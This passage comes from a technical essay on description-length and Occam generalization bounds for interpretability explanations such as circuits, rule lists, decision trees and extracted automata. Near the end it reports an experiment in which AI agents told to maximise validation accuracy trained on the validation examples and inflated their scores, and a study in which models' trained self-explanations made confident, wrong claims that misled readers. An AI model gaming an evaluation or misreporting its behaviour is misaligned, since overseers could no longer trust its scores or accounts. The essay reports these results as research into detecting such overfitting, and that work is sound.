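Circuits of equal size have equal description lengths in the simplest code, so the bound ranks them only by their empirical disagreement. The ranking's reliability therefore depends on how disagreement is measured. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested the standard measures on circuits from four discovery methods, using four tasks in pretrained language models. For each pair of circuits of equal size, it checked whether the circuit with the better KL score on 100 prompts agreed less often with the model's answers on 100 other prompts.

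With donor values, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss from following the score was about one to two percentage points. Some of these reversals may be noise, since 100 prompts with three donors each give only 300 answers when each prompt has one answer, and one point is then three answers. If a researcher used the 100 prompts to choose among 30 circuits, the Occam margin would be 0.18, or 18 percentage points, so the bound could not separate circuits that differ by one or two points.

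Noise can't explain all of the results. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly swapped components of known circuits while keeping circuit size constant. When they used zeros for the year task, the worse circuit got the better KL score in 53% of pairs, and the average loss was 26 points. Scores based on logits or probabilities often produced the same errors as KL.

The paper attributes these ranking reversals to overwriting the excluded edges, which changes the inputs of the remaining components. A circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacement values, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less accurately. To test this, the researchers selected 100 reversals that persisted on new prompts and restored the original signals on some of the excluded edges. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, which made success easier,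 but they required each one to work on held-out prompts.

A researcher who cares about answers should therefore bound the disagreement in answers directly, instead of choosing by KL and hoping that a low KL means the answers agree. However, the agreement score in this study also comes from circuits running on donor values, so it too measures the circuit in an altered environment.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the circuit's performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore require the circuit to perform similarly to the model when the same heads are disabled in both. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, comes within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference, while the full circuit differs by 0.46. Specifying the smaller circuit's heads takes 60 bits instead of 95. On these measures, a search for the smallest bound would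 select the smaller circuit, although it predicts the effects of disabling heads much less accurately.

The Occam bound can include this test if each "input" is a prompt and a random set of heads to disable, but it then covers only the average over random sets. For their full circuit, Wang and colleagues found small differences with random sets, but when they searched for the worst set, they found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

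*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where it follows the same intermediate steps. It defines explanatory faithfulness by how closely the activations the explanation implies match the model's own at each layer. The Occam bound would allow a distance between activations as the measure of disagreement, provided the distance is capped and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For circuits, this distance would also show some of the changes that replacement values cause in the remaining components.

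### Guarantees that do not rest on sampling new inputs

*Certified Circuits* (2026) gives a guarantee about the search for a circuit rather than the circuit's predictions. It runs a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples, combines the results, and certifies which components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. This addresses the worry that a circuit depends on a few particular prompts. But a method can return the same inaccurate circuit every time, so researchers still need to test how much a stable circuit disagrees with the model.

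Hadad and colleagues go further by using formal verification. They join the network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then checks that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region around the given images. The resulting certificate needs no prior because the method doesn't sample inputs.

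On four image tasks, circuits chosen by checking sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Verified circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger. A variant of the method certifies circuits over a continuous range of replacement values for the excluded parts instead of a range of inputs, which removes the arbitrary choice between replacing those parts with zeros or with averages.

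Hadad and colleagues also show that removing components one at a time can stop too early. In a toy network of six components, three can remain although one would be enough, because removing any one of the three makes the circuit unfaithful. This can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they prove that certain combined certificates for inputs and replacement values have this property. The unnecessary components would add bits to the description used in an Occam bound.

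The main obstacle to verifying circuits is computing time. Finding a verified circuit in small vision networks took between three and 90 minutes on average, compared with well under a second for sampling. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. A sampling bound with 10,000 prompts needs 10,000 runs of the model and 10,000 of the circuit, whatever the model's size, though each run takes longer for a larger model.

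A researcher could combine the two kinds of guarantee by drawing new images at random, running the verifier on the region around each, and recording a disagreement of 1 whenever it fails to certify the circuit. The Occam bound then puts an upper limit on how often certification would fail for images from the whole distribution. If the researcher had fixed the circuit before drawing 100 new images and the verifier certified it around all of them, the failure rate would be at most 3% at 95% confidence.

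## Rules, decision trees and automata fitted to a model's outputs

A surrogate explanation imitates a network's answers with something a person can read, such as a short list of rules. Unlike a circuit, it is not built from the network's own parts. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and records 100 yes-or-no features about each applicant, such as "has missed a payment". An analyst runs the network on past applications and searches for rules that reproduce its answers. Each application on which the rules and the network differ counts as one disagreement.

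The bank may know how only 500 past loans turned out, but it can score the rules on all 10,000 applications in its files, because the right answer for each application is the network's output. The number of real applications limits only the evaluation. During the search, the analyst can also make up applications and run the network on them.

Made-up inputs can mislead the search, however. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that computes $x_1-\beta x_1x_2^2$, where $x_2$ is 0 in all real data. On real inputs the output is $x_1$, but a linear explanation fitted to Gaussian noise around zero gives $x_1$ a weight of $1-\beta$. If $\beta=3$, the explanation implies that the output falls by 2 for each unit increase in $x_1$, when on real data it rises by 1. But if a third feature always equals $x_1$ in the real data, only made-up inputs can show which of the two the model uses. It is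 reasonable to search with both kinds of input and evaluate on real ones.

### A code for rule lists

A program reads a rule list from the top and stops at the first rule that applies: "If the applicant has missed a payment and has no regular income, refuse. Otherwise, if ..., approve. Otherwise, refuse." A simple code for such lists over $d$ features specifies:

- the number of rules $K$, in $2\lfloor\log_2 K\rfloor+1$ bits
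- the number of conditions $c$ in each rule, in two bits if the limit is four
- which features the conditions use, in $\log_2\binom{d}{c}$ bits, and whether each must be "yes" or "no", in $c$ bits
- the output of each rule and the default output, in one bit each.

With 100 features, a rule with two conditions takes 17.3 bits and a list of five such rules takes 92 bits. At 95% confidence, the margin for this list is 0.183 with 1,000 applications and 0.058 with 10,000. With 10,000 applications, adding a sixth rule lowers the bound only if it removes about 50 disagreements. Adding a third condition to an existing rule takes six bits, so it has to remove about 18 disagreements to lower the bound.

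If all the rules have the same output, their order makes no difference. The code can then specify the output once and count all 120 orders of the five rules as one explanation, which saves about 12 bits.

### Checking the textbook code for trees

A decision tree asks about one feature at a time and follows the branch for the answer until it reaches a leaf, which contains the prediction. The usual code appears in Shalev-Shwartz's lecture course and in the textbook chapter *Decision Trees* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). It lists the nodes in depth-first order and ends with a stop marker. Each entry is one of $d+3$ symbols: a test of one of the $d$ features, a "yes" leaf, a "no" leaf or the marker. A tree with $N$ nodes therefore has a description length of

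$$L=(N+1)\log_2(d+3).$$

For 15 nodes and 100 features, this is $16\times 6.69$, or 107 bits, and the margin for 10,000 inputs is 0.062.

If we draw symbols uniformly at random until the stop marker appears, we get each tree with probability $(d+3)^{-(N+1)}$, so the weights sum to at most 1 and the code is valid. The entries can be fractional numbers of bits because the theorem uses only the weights. *Risk analysis for tree predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) rounds each entry up to seven bits and also encodes the number of nodes, for a total of 119 bits.

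Both sets of lecture notes then put the number of bits into the bound without multiplying it by $\ln 2$. The resulting bound is valid but looser than necessary. For the 107-bit tree, the margin is 0.074 instead of 0.062.

The code itself is also wasteful. It spends 6.7 bits on every leaf, although a leaf has only two possible values. The stop marker is unnecessary too, because a reader can tell when every branch has ended. A more compact code uses one bit to say whether a node is a test or a leaf, then $\log_2 d$ bits for the feature or one bit for the leaf's answer. A tree with $k$ tests has $k+1$ leaves, so its length is

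$$L=k\log_2 d+3k+2.$$

The 15-node tree has seven tests and takes 70 bits to describe. With equal weights, the description can't be much shorter. By Cesa-Bianchi's exact count, there are about $2^{63}$ trees of this size, so a reader who already knew the number of nodes would still need 63 bits.

These are the description lengths under the two codes, with margins for 10,000 inputs:

| Tree | Textbook code | Margin | Compact code | Margin |
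|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nodes, 100 yes-or-no features | 107 bits | 0.062 | 70 bits | 0.051 |
| 15 nodes, 1,000 yes-or-no features | 160 bits | 0.075 | 93 bits | 0.058 |
| 15 nodes, 100 numeric features, 8-bit thresholds | 234 bits | 0.091 | 126 bits | 0.067 |
| 15 nodes, 100 numeric features, 32-bit thresholds | 618 bits | 0.147 | 294 bits | 0.102 |
| 127 nodes, 100 yes-or-no features | 856 bits | 0.173 | 610 bits | 0.146 |

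Having ten times as many features adds only 3.3 bits per test to a tree's description, while extra depth can add far more. A full tree that is one level deeper consists of a new root and two trees of the old depth, so its description is slightly more than twice as long (Guestrin 2013, *learning theory*). Doubling a full tree's depth from three to six raises the number of tests from seven to 63. If every test has a leaf on one side, however, a tree of depth six has only 13 nodes, six of them tests, and is equivalent to a rule list with one condition per rule.

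Each test on a numeric feature such as income needs a threshold, and storing the thresholds as 32-bit numbers makes the compact description four times as long. Few surrogates need that much precision. The analyst could allow only 16 thresholds, set at quantiles of income in another data set, so that each takes four bits. Tree-fitting software usually places a threshold between two values from the data it was given. If those data include the evaluation sample, recording the threshold as "between the 40th and 41st applicant" does not give a valid code, because the meaning of the codeword depends on the sample. The analyst has to round the threshold to a grid fixed in advance or, as described earlier, use a Gaussian posterior.

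Cesa-Bianchi notes that a large enough tree can compute any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no features. A tree can therefore match the network on the whole sample unless the network, which may use other information, treats two applicants with the same features differently. The tree should stop growing when another test would no longer lower the bound. With the compact code and 10,000 inputs, an eighth test has to remove about 32 disagreements to lower it. Finding the tree with the smallest bound is computationally intractable in general, so programs choose one test at a time, and the guarantee holds for whatever tree they return.

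Both codes give every leaf the same number of bits, even if only three applicants reach it. *Generalization Bounds for Decision Trees*, by Mansour and McAllester, derives a bound that depends on the tree's structure and the sample, and is tighter for unbalanced trees. Golea, Bartlett and colleagues replace the number of leaves with an "effective" number, which is small when most of the data end up in a few leaves. They give similar results for sets of rules joined by OR.

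### The length of a published rule set

Rules can also describe a single feature inside a language model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives such rules for GPT-2 small. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into features, on the input and output of each attention head. The basic rule names two input features, a key and a query, and predicts that the output feature fires if the current token activates the query and the same or an earlier token activates the key. For example, one output feature fires on "then" when "If" appears earlier.

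A single rule explains most of the behaviour of the "If ... then" feature. Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 rules joined by OR describe most features well, although in later layers features tend to need more rules and the rules tend to fit less closely.

The rules for each output feature come from a shortlist of 10,000 query-key pairs, made up of the 100 keys that most promote the feature and, for each key, the 100 queries that attend to it most. The shortlist depends only on the networks' weights, so it can serve as a prior. Choosing 100 of the 10,000 pairs takes 803 bits, and stating the number of rules another 13. With 10,000 passages the margin is 0.169, and a margin of 0.05 would require about 114,000 passages. The single "If ... then" rule takes 14 bits and has a margin of 0.025 with 10,000 passages. Without a shortlist, 100 pairs drawn from a dictionary of 25,000 input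 features, for instance, would take about 2,400 bits.

As with circuits, the 816 bits matter only if the search used the evaluation passages. Friedman and colleagues rank the pairs by the weights alone or by gradients computed on training passages, and test the rules on other passages, so the top 100 pairs in their rankings need no correction for the search. But their positive examples come from the 100 passages with the strongest activations, so the test provides no guarantee for passages with weaker activations.

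The rules for some features also need exceptions. One feature fires on "com" after "://" at the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. Friedman and colleagues found that 5% to 25% of passages that match a rule also contain a suppressing feature. They point out that people are unlikely to discover such exceptions by reading a feature's top examples.

An exception that names one suppressing feature from a dictionary of 25,000 adds about 15 bits to the description. With 10,000 passages, adding the exception to a single rule lowers the bound if it removes more than about 85 disagreements. If the description already contains 100 rules, the exception has to remove only about 15 disagreements, because the bound's margin grows with the square root of the description's length, so the same number of extra bits increases it less.

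### Rules that cover only some inputs

A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant a reason, and a single rule is easier to give than a whole decision tree. The rule might be "if the applicant has missed a payment and has no regular income, the network refuses". It makes no prediction about applicants who don't meet both conditions. People often call such a rule an anchor, after a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018.

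The error of a local rule is how often it disagrees with the model on the inputs it covers, so the sample size $n$ in the bound is the number of covered inputs, just as it was the number of firings for a neuron label's precision. If the rule covers 2% of 10,000 applications, $n$ is 200.

The analyst also chose the covered region after seeing data, so the description has to include the rule's conditions as well as the one bit for the output. Suppose the network's answers were coin tosses and each possible rule covered ten applications. With 100 features there are 19,800 ways to choose two conditions, and in about 39 of those regions the network would give all ten applications the same answer by chance.

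The full rule takes 17.3 bits, or 12 nats, to encode. If it matches the model on all 200 applications it covers, its true rate of disagreement with the model in that region is at most 0.075 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.015 for a rule fixed in advance. If it covers only 20 applications, the bound is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful.

The Occam bound holds for every rule in the code at once, so the bank can give each applicant a different rule and calculate all the guarantees from the same 10,000 applications. If it instead tested the rules on held-out data, it would have to divide $\delta$ among all the rules it gave out, which adds 6.9 nats for 1,000 rules. If half the data were held out, a flawless rule with 100 covered applications in the test half would have a bound of 0.099. Using all 200 covered applications both to choose the rule and to calculate its bound gives a tighter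 bound of 0.075.

Li and colleagues study local explanations of a different form. Every point $x'$ has its own simple function $g_{x'}$, for example a linear one, which approximates the model $f$ near that point. Their measure of fit draws an input $x$ from the data distribution, then draws a nearby point $x'$ from a neighbourhood $N_x$, and uses the explanation for $x'$ to predict the model's output at $x$:

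$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big].$$

They prove that, with high probability, this error is at most its average on the sample plus a term of order

$$\rho\,\hat{\mathcal R}(\mathcal G_{\text{local}})\,\ln n.$$

There is no prior over individual explanations. The quantity $\hat{\mathcal R}(\mathcal G_{\text{local}})$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class of simple functions, which measures how well the best function in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sample inputs. This complexity typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The disjointedness factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt n$ if none overlap, in which case the added term no longer shrinks as the sample grows.

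Li and colleagues work out a simplified case in which each neighbourhood covers the same share $q$ of the distribution and $\rho$ equals $1/\sqrt q$. The added term then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{qn}$, ignoring the logarithm. As with anchors, it depends on how many of the sampled inputs a neighbourhood covers, which is about $qn$. With 10,000 inputs and neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of the distribution, the term is about as large as it would be for a single simple function fitted to 100 inputs.

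On several standard regression data sets, $\rho$ grew only like $n^{0.2}$ at some neighbourhood widths, and the fit did not get sharply worse. The gap between sampled and new inputs mostly narrowed as the neighbourhoods grew wider, as the theorem predicts. For images and other data with many dimensions, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial. The theorem covers only the average over all the local explanations, so it does not guarantee that a particular applicant's explanation is accurate. The Occam bound on anchors does apply to each rule separately.

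*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) studies the reverse case, in which the researcher decides in advance what a model's explanations should look like, for example that they should ignore an image's background, and trains the model to comply. A model that complies on a sample will also roughly comply on new inputs, but here the possible gap between the two depends on the complexity of a class built from all the models that training could have produced. This class is much harder to keep small than a set of short rules.

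### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each symbol. If the network then accepts or rejects the sequence, a finite automaton is a natural surrogate for it. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol, and a list of the states in which it accepts.

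Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language. L* treats two prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that gives a string in the language when added to one but not the other. Once its table of answers is consistent, it proposes the smallest automaton that fits the table and makes an equivalence query, which either confirms the automaton or returns a string on which it fails. Each counterexample leads to a new proposal with more states.

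In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use a trained network to answer these questions. Membership queries only require running the network, but answering an equivalence query exactly is probably intractable. They therefore divide the network's internal states into a few groups to build a second, rough automaton, and compare it with the one from L*. Wherever the two disagree, they run the network to see which is wrong. Every counterexample found this way is real, but Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

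Random sampling can also answer an equivalence query, with a guarantee. Draw strings from a fixed distribution and accept the proposal if it agrees with the network on all of them. If the true disagreement of the $i$-th proposal is greater than $\varepsilon$, it passes a test on $n_i$ fresh strings with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n_i}$. Angluin's test uses

$$n_i=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+i\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

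strings, rounded up, which makes this probability at most $\delta\,2^{-i}$. The sum over all proposals is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the search never accepts an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings.

This is the Occam bound for explanations that make no errors, with a description length of $i$ bits. The prior gives the $i$-th automaton proposed a weight of $2^{-i}$, regardless of its size. Weiss and colleagues mention that extraction can produce automata with more than 30,000 states. The table for one of these takes more than 900,000 bits to write down, even with only two symbols, but if the automaton were the tenth proposal, its description length in the bound would be ten bits.

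The weights $2^{-i}$ fall faster than necessary. The weights $1/(i(i+1))$ also sum to 1 and suit long searches better. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 95% confidence, the tests need these numbers of strings:

| Proposal | Weight $2^{-i}$ | Weight $1/(i(i+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 369 | 369 |
| 10th | 993 | 770 |
| 50th | 3,766 | 1,084 |
| 100th | 7,232 | 1,222 |

The test stops at the first disagreement, so a bad proposal rarely uses all the strings allotted to it. A proposal that is wrong on a tenth of strings is rejected after ten strings on average. If L* or the method of Weiss and colleagues finds its counterexamples in some other way and the researcher tests only the final automaton, 300 fresh strings are enough.

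The prior that weights automata by order of proposal is valid only because each automaton is proposed before anyone draws the strings that test it. If the sample is reused, the second proposal depends on which counterexample the sample contains. Many different automata could then come second, and the prior would have to give each a weight of 1/4, so the weights would sum to more than 1. Giving a one-bit codeword to whichever label won had the same flaw.

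If the researcher reuses a sample, they have to encode the automaton. An automaton with ten states and two symbols takes 83 bits, or 65 if the code ignores how the states other than the first are numbered. At 65 bits, the automaton must agree with the network on about 4,800 strings to guarantee a disagreement rate of at most 0.01. If the researcher instead tests each proposal on fresh strings and this automaton is the tenth, it needs 993 strings for the same guarantee. Rejecting the first nine takes about 90 more if each was wrong on a tenth of strings.

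The order of proposal can also serve as a prior for other explanations. If a researcher revises a feature label nine times and uses a new batch of passages for each version, they can apply the square-root form of the bound with ten bits for the tenth label, or 6.8 bits with the weights that decrease more slowly. When the researcher reused a single batch of 100 passages, it took 60 bits to count all the labels they might have reached.

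The guarantee depends on how the researcher draws the strings. Suppose a network recognises balanced brackets, and the test uses random strings of 30 brackets. Only 0.9% of these are balanced, so an automaton that rejects everything meets a tolerance of 0.01. Weiss and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that had scored 100% on their training and test sets for simple languages. By extracting automata, they discovered that some of these networks had not learned the intended language, and found strings that the networks misclassified.

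## Explanations measured by the shortest message to an informed reader

The codes for circuits, trees and automata spell out every edge, threshold and state, as if the reader knew nothing else. A reader with general knowledge needs far fewer words. For example, the judge of a feature label about rivers doesn't need a list of river names. Other explanations can be shortened in the same way if we measure each by the length of the shortest message that lets an informed reader who has never seen the evaluation sample rebuild the predictions.

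In terms of the Occam bound, the reader is the decoder, and the prior is a set of weights over messages. If message $m$ has weight $P(m)$ and the reader turns it into the predictor $\Phi(m)$, then a predictor $h$ has the weight

$$P(h)=\sum_{m:\,\Phi(m)=h}P(m).$$

Even if all messages of the same length have equal weight, most of the weight goes to predictors that the reader can build from a few words, no matter how long their descriptions would be in a code that assumes no background knowledge. The reader's knowledge acts as a prior, and the bound is valid as long as that knowledge does not depend on the evaluation sample.

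### The referee who slept through the test set

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. For years, researchers tuned networks against the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, so published error rates might be partly due to luck. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) bounds the effect of that luck using the number of bits a referee would need to reproduce a network. The imaginary referee knows everything that was known about mathematics and machine learning when the test set was created, but nothing discovered since.

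A description may therefore include "momentum 0.9" without defining momentum, because momentum was a familiar training technique before 2012. Batch normalisation, a method for rescaling signals inside a network, came later, and researchers may have adopted it because it did well on this test set. A description that uses it therefore has to define it in full, which takes about 100 bits. For a technique in an old textbook, the book's ISBN and a page number are enough.

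AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, is a borderline case. Its developers worked on the 2010 data and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began, so the referee may be allowed to know their recipe. Arora and Zhang report results with and without this knowledge. They also count the bits in English text in two ways, either at one bit per character, roughly what good language models achieve on encyclopedia text, or at ten bits per word, enough to pick a word from a controlled vocabulary of 875. They write equations and network layouts as graphs and count the bits needed to list the connections.

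The errors below are top-5 errors, meaning that a photograph counts as wrong only if all five of the network's best guesses are wrong. The bounds hold at 95% confidence.

| Network and measured error | English | Bits, AlexNet known | Bound | Bits, AlexNet unknown | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 4.49% | per character | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152, 4.49% | per word | 556 | 7.89% | 1,032 | 9.49% |
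| DenseNet-264, 5.29% | per character | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264, 5.29% | per word | 454 | 8.47% | 980 | 10.35% |

Writing out the parameters of such a network would take millions of bits and make the bound vacuous. The description needs only a few hundred bits because the referee has the training images and can retrain the network. The bound does not depend on how many networks researchers tried over the years. With the longest description of ResNet-152, the sharper form of the Occam bound would lower 9.49% to about 8.9%.

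The bit counts are estimates, though. Nobody has written the 875-word dictionary for machine learning, and one bit per character is an average over long texts. The referee's list of ten basic layer types contains only techniques that predate the test set, but Arora and Zhang chose the ten in 2021, when they knew which networks they wanted to describe. A list made in 2012 might have been longer, and each choice from it would then have taken more bits. Arora and Zhang concede in their blog post, *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, that a different coding scheme might give an overfitting estimate of 6% or 7% for these networks instead of 5%.

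The guarantee is also limited because the referee trains from new random numbers and gets a different network of similar accuracy. Strictly, the theorem covers the referee's network, and it covers the published one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

### Messages between AI agents

Arora and Zhang had to imagine their referee, because no expert can forget the last nine years. A language model can start every conversation without any memory of the previous one, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to actually run the test in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They applied it to training strategies (recipes for training a model on a given data set) found by AI agents, not to explanations of a model.

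The experiment uses three agents, all running on Claude Opus. The *explorer* edits a training program, trains a model, sees its score on a validation set and tries again, in some cases several hundred times. The *compressor* reads the record of that search and writes a message of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh *reproducer* receives the message, the training data and some starter code. It has no access to the validation set or the explorer's program, and it is told not to do any tuning of its own. The eight data sets include census records, photographs, film reviews and a language-modelling corpus.

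Each time the explorer reached a new best score, Bertran and colleagues had its strategy compressed into a short message and the model rebuilt from that message. With 32 tokens, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. One language-modelling strategy departed from the default settings in about 30 ways, and its compressed form begins "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn". Compressing it to 16 tokens caused no loss of performance, but at eight tokens the message had no room for the batch size and two other settings, and performance collapsed.

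Reproducers that received an empty message did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the messages did carry information. But the 5% criterion is lenient on some data sets. On the film reviews, reproducers with an empty message averaged 91.1% accuracy, and the best model from a parallel set of searches reached 94.3%. The relative gap is 3.5%, so an empty message would probably have passed there, and also on the census data. The message clearly mattered on a synthetic gene-expression data set, where the corresponding figures are 61.8% and 74.9%.

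Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting on purpose. They told the explorer to maximise validation accuracy above all else, let it read the validation examples, and in five cases used a much smaller validation set. The explorer soon began to train on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, its validation score was more than 10% better than its score on fresh data. Fresh reproducers working from 128-token messages scored more than 5% worse than the explorer's validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at six of the other 64.

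The overfitting in this test was easy to detect. A reproducer without the validation data cannot benefit from training on them, so a score inflated by 10% will nearly always fail a 5% test. How well the method would detect an inflation of one or two percentage points is unknown. The six false alarms also matter, because a strategy can fail to reproduce just because the message was too short to describe it.

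### The bound on the rebuilt model

There are at most $|V|^{B+1}$ messages of up to $B$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$. Giving them equal weight leads to the bound that Bertran and colleagues state for the rebuilt model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on the validation set differs from its true error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\ln\frac{2}{\delta}+(B+1)\ln|V|\right)}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 32-token message, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.196 for 5,000 validation examples and 0.062 for 50,000. Both are much larger than the gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed in ordinary searches. Equal weights are wasteful here, as they were for feature labels, and a language model's token probabilities could replace them. Bertran and colleagues say it is an open question how to build such a prior for the dense shorthand that agents write.

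The formula's guarantee doesn't cover the explorer's own model, because that model depends on the validation set through the whole search, while the rebuilt model depends on it only through the message. If the two models score alike, that is evidence that the explorer found a compressible strategy, but the guarantee still applies only to the rebuilt model.

### Counting what the searcher learned

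Another bound does cover the explorer's own model. It depends on how much information the explorer received from the validation set, rather than on the length of what the explorer produced. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* gives the general rule. Suppose a statement would be false with probability at most $\beta$ if the analyst had learned nothing from the sample. If everything the analyst learned from the sample fits into $k$ bits, the statement is false with probability at most $2^k\beta$, because the analyst could have learned only $2^k$ different things and the union bound adds up their failure probabilities.

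*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies this reasoning to prediction contests, where entrants submit repeatedly and watch a public leaderboard. Its mechanism reveals a new score, rounded, only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set amount. The leaderboard's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of a leaderboard that reveals every score can grow with the square root of that number.

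Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further, to one bit per query, which tells the explorer whether the new model beat the best one so far. They allowed 50 queries and stopped the search after seven improvements. For the proof, fix the explorer's random numbers. Its next step then depends only on the answers it has received, so each possible sequence of answers leads to one particular model, whatever the validation set contains. The first answer is always "improved", because there is nothing to beat. The model at the $j$-th improvement is therefore one of at most

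$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$$

models, and with $\delta_j=0.05/7$ as the failure probability for each improvement, its margin is $\sqrt{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)/(2n)}$. For $n=5{,}000$:

| Improvement | Possible answer sequences | Bits | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 17.7 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 23.7 | 4.7 |

If the explorer had seen exact scores, each answer could have taken 5,001 values, and the margin for its fiftieth model would be 20.5 points. On all eight data sets, explorers given one-bit answers did as well on fresh data as those given numerical scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the explorers were mostly choosing between strategies that differed enough that a yes or no was sufficient. On the five classification tasks, a sharper formula gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points,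 and the actual gaps between scores on validation and fresh data were at most 1.9 points.

### Giving an explanation to a fresh reader

Both bounds can apply to explanations as well as training strategies. To apply the message bound, the researcher searches for an explanation by any method, with full access to the evaluation sample, and then writes it within a token limit. A fresh reader receives only that text and predicts the model's behaviour on each evaluation input. The reader's disagreement with the model on these inputs, plus the margin for the message's length, is an upper bound on the reader's true disagreement.

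The judge of a feature label is already such a reader. The reader can do more to reconstruct a larger explanation, such as the circuit of 68 edges, which needs 712 bits if all circuits of a given size have equal weight. Suppose the reader has the model's weights, a program for overwriting edges, and prompts from outside the evaluation sample. The reader could then reconstruct the circuit from a message of up to 20 tokens with instructions to rank the edges by attribution score on those prompts and keep the top 68. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this message takes at most 349 bits, which reduces the margin from 0.158 to 0.111 for 10,000 evaluation prompts.

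This works only if a short recipe leads to the circuit. If the researcher picked edges one by one because they removed errors on the evaluation prompts, the reader will rebuild a somewhat different circuit with a higher disagreement. The difference between the two circuits' disagreement scores is a warning sign of overfitting, as it was for the overfitted training strategies, but it isn't proof. Some accurate explanations are long, and one that needs 100 separate rules to describe a feature would also fail a 32-token test.

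Researchers already use tests of this kind, without the bounds, under the name *simulatability*. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to describe their own behaviour, calls an explanation useful if it helps an outside party predict what the model will do. Its example is a model that states that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but the statement, if true, is a good explanation.

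The main difficulty is that an informed reader may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models of up to 15 billion parameters as readers and asked them to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test examples were ones the classifier got wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several data sets, readers who saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7, so they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

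Adding explanations changed little. In one comparison, one method explained the class "dentist" with a list beginning with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other with an irrelevant list about scholarship and professors, yet both methods had an average score of 0.712. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" forced readers to use the explanations, but then the best-scoring explanation merely revealed which class each label stood for.

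As with judges that do well without using a feature label, the bound remains valid, but the good performance doesn't come from the explanation. Researchers can correct for this by running the same reader with and without the message and bounding the difference. On each input the difference lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as before, so the margin doubles. If the measured improvement is 0.05, it takes about 2,400 inputs to show with 95% confidence that a message fixed in advance improves predictions at all. If the researcher chose the message on the same inputs and it takes 17.4 nats, like the shortest hate-speech prompt, it takes about 16,300. A formula that uses the observed variance would need fewer, since most predictions do not change.

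The result also depends on the reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave transcripts of a model's behaviour to five language models of different strengths, with and without the model's own explanation. The original explanations did not help. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A guarantee obtained with one reader therefore does not apply to another model or to a person.

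### Limited feedback in a search for explanations

The feedback bound is easier to transfer, because it involves no reader and no message. The evaluation prompts sit behind a program that accepts a candidate explanation and answers only whether it beats the best so far. The researcher explores on other prompts and uses the program sparingly. With 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 10,000 evaluation prompts, the one-sided margin is at most 0.033 at 95% confidence, whatever the explanation looks like:

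| Explanation | Margin from its length | Margin from the feedback |
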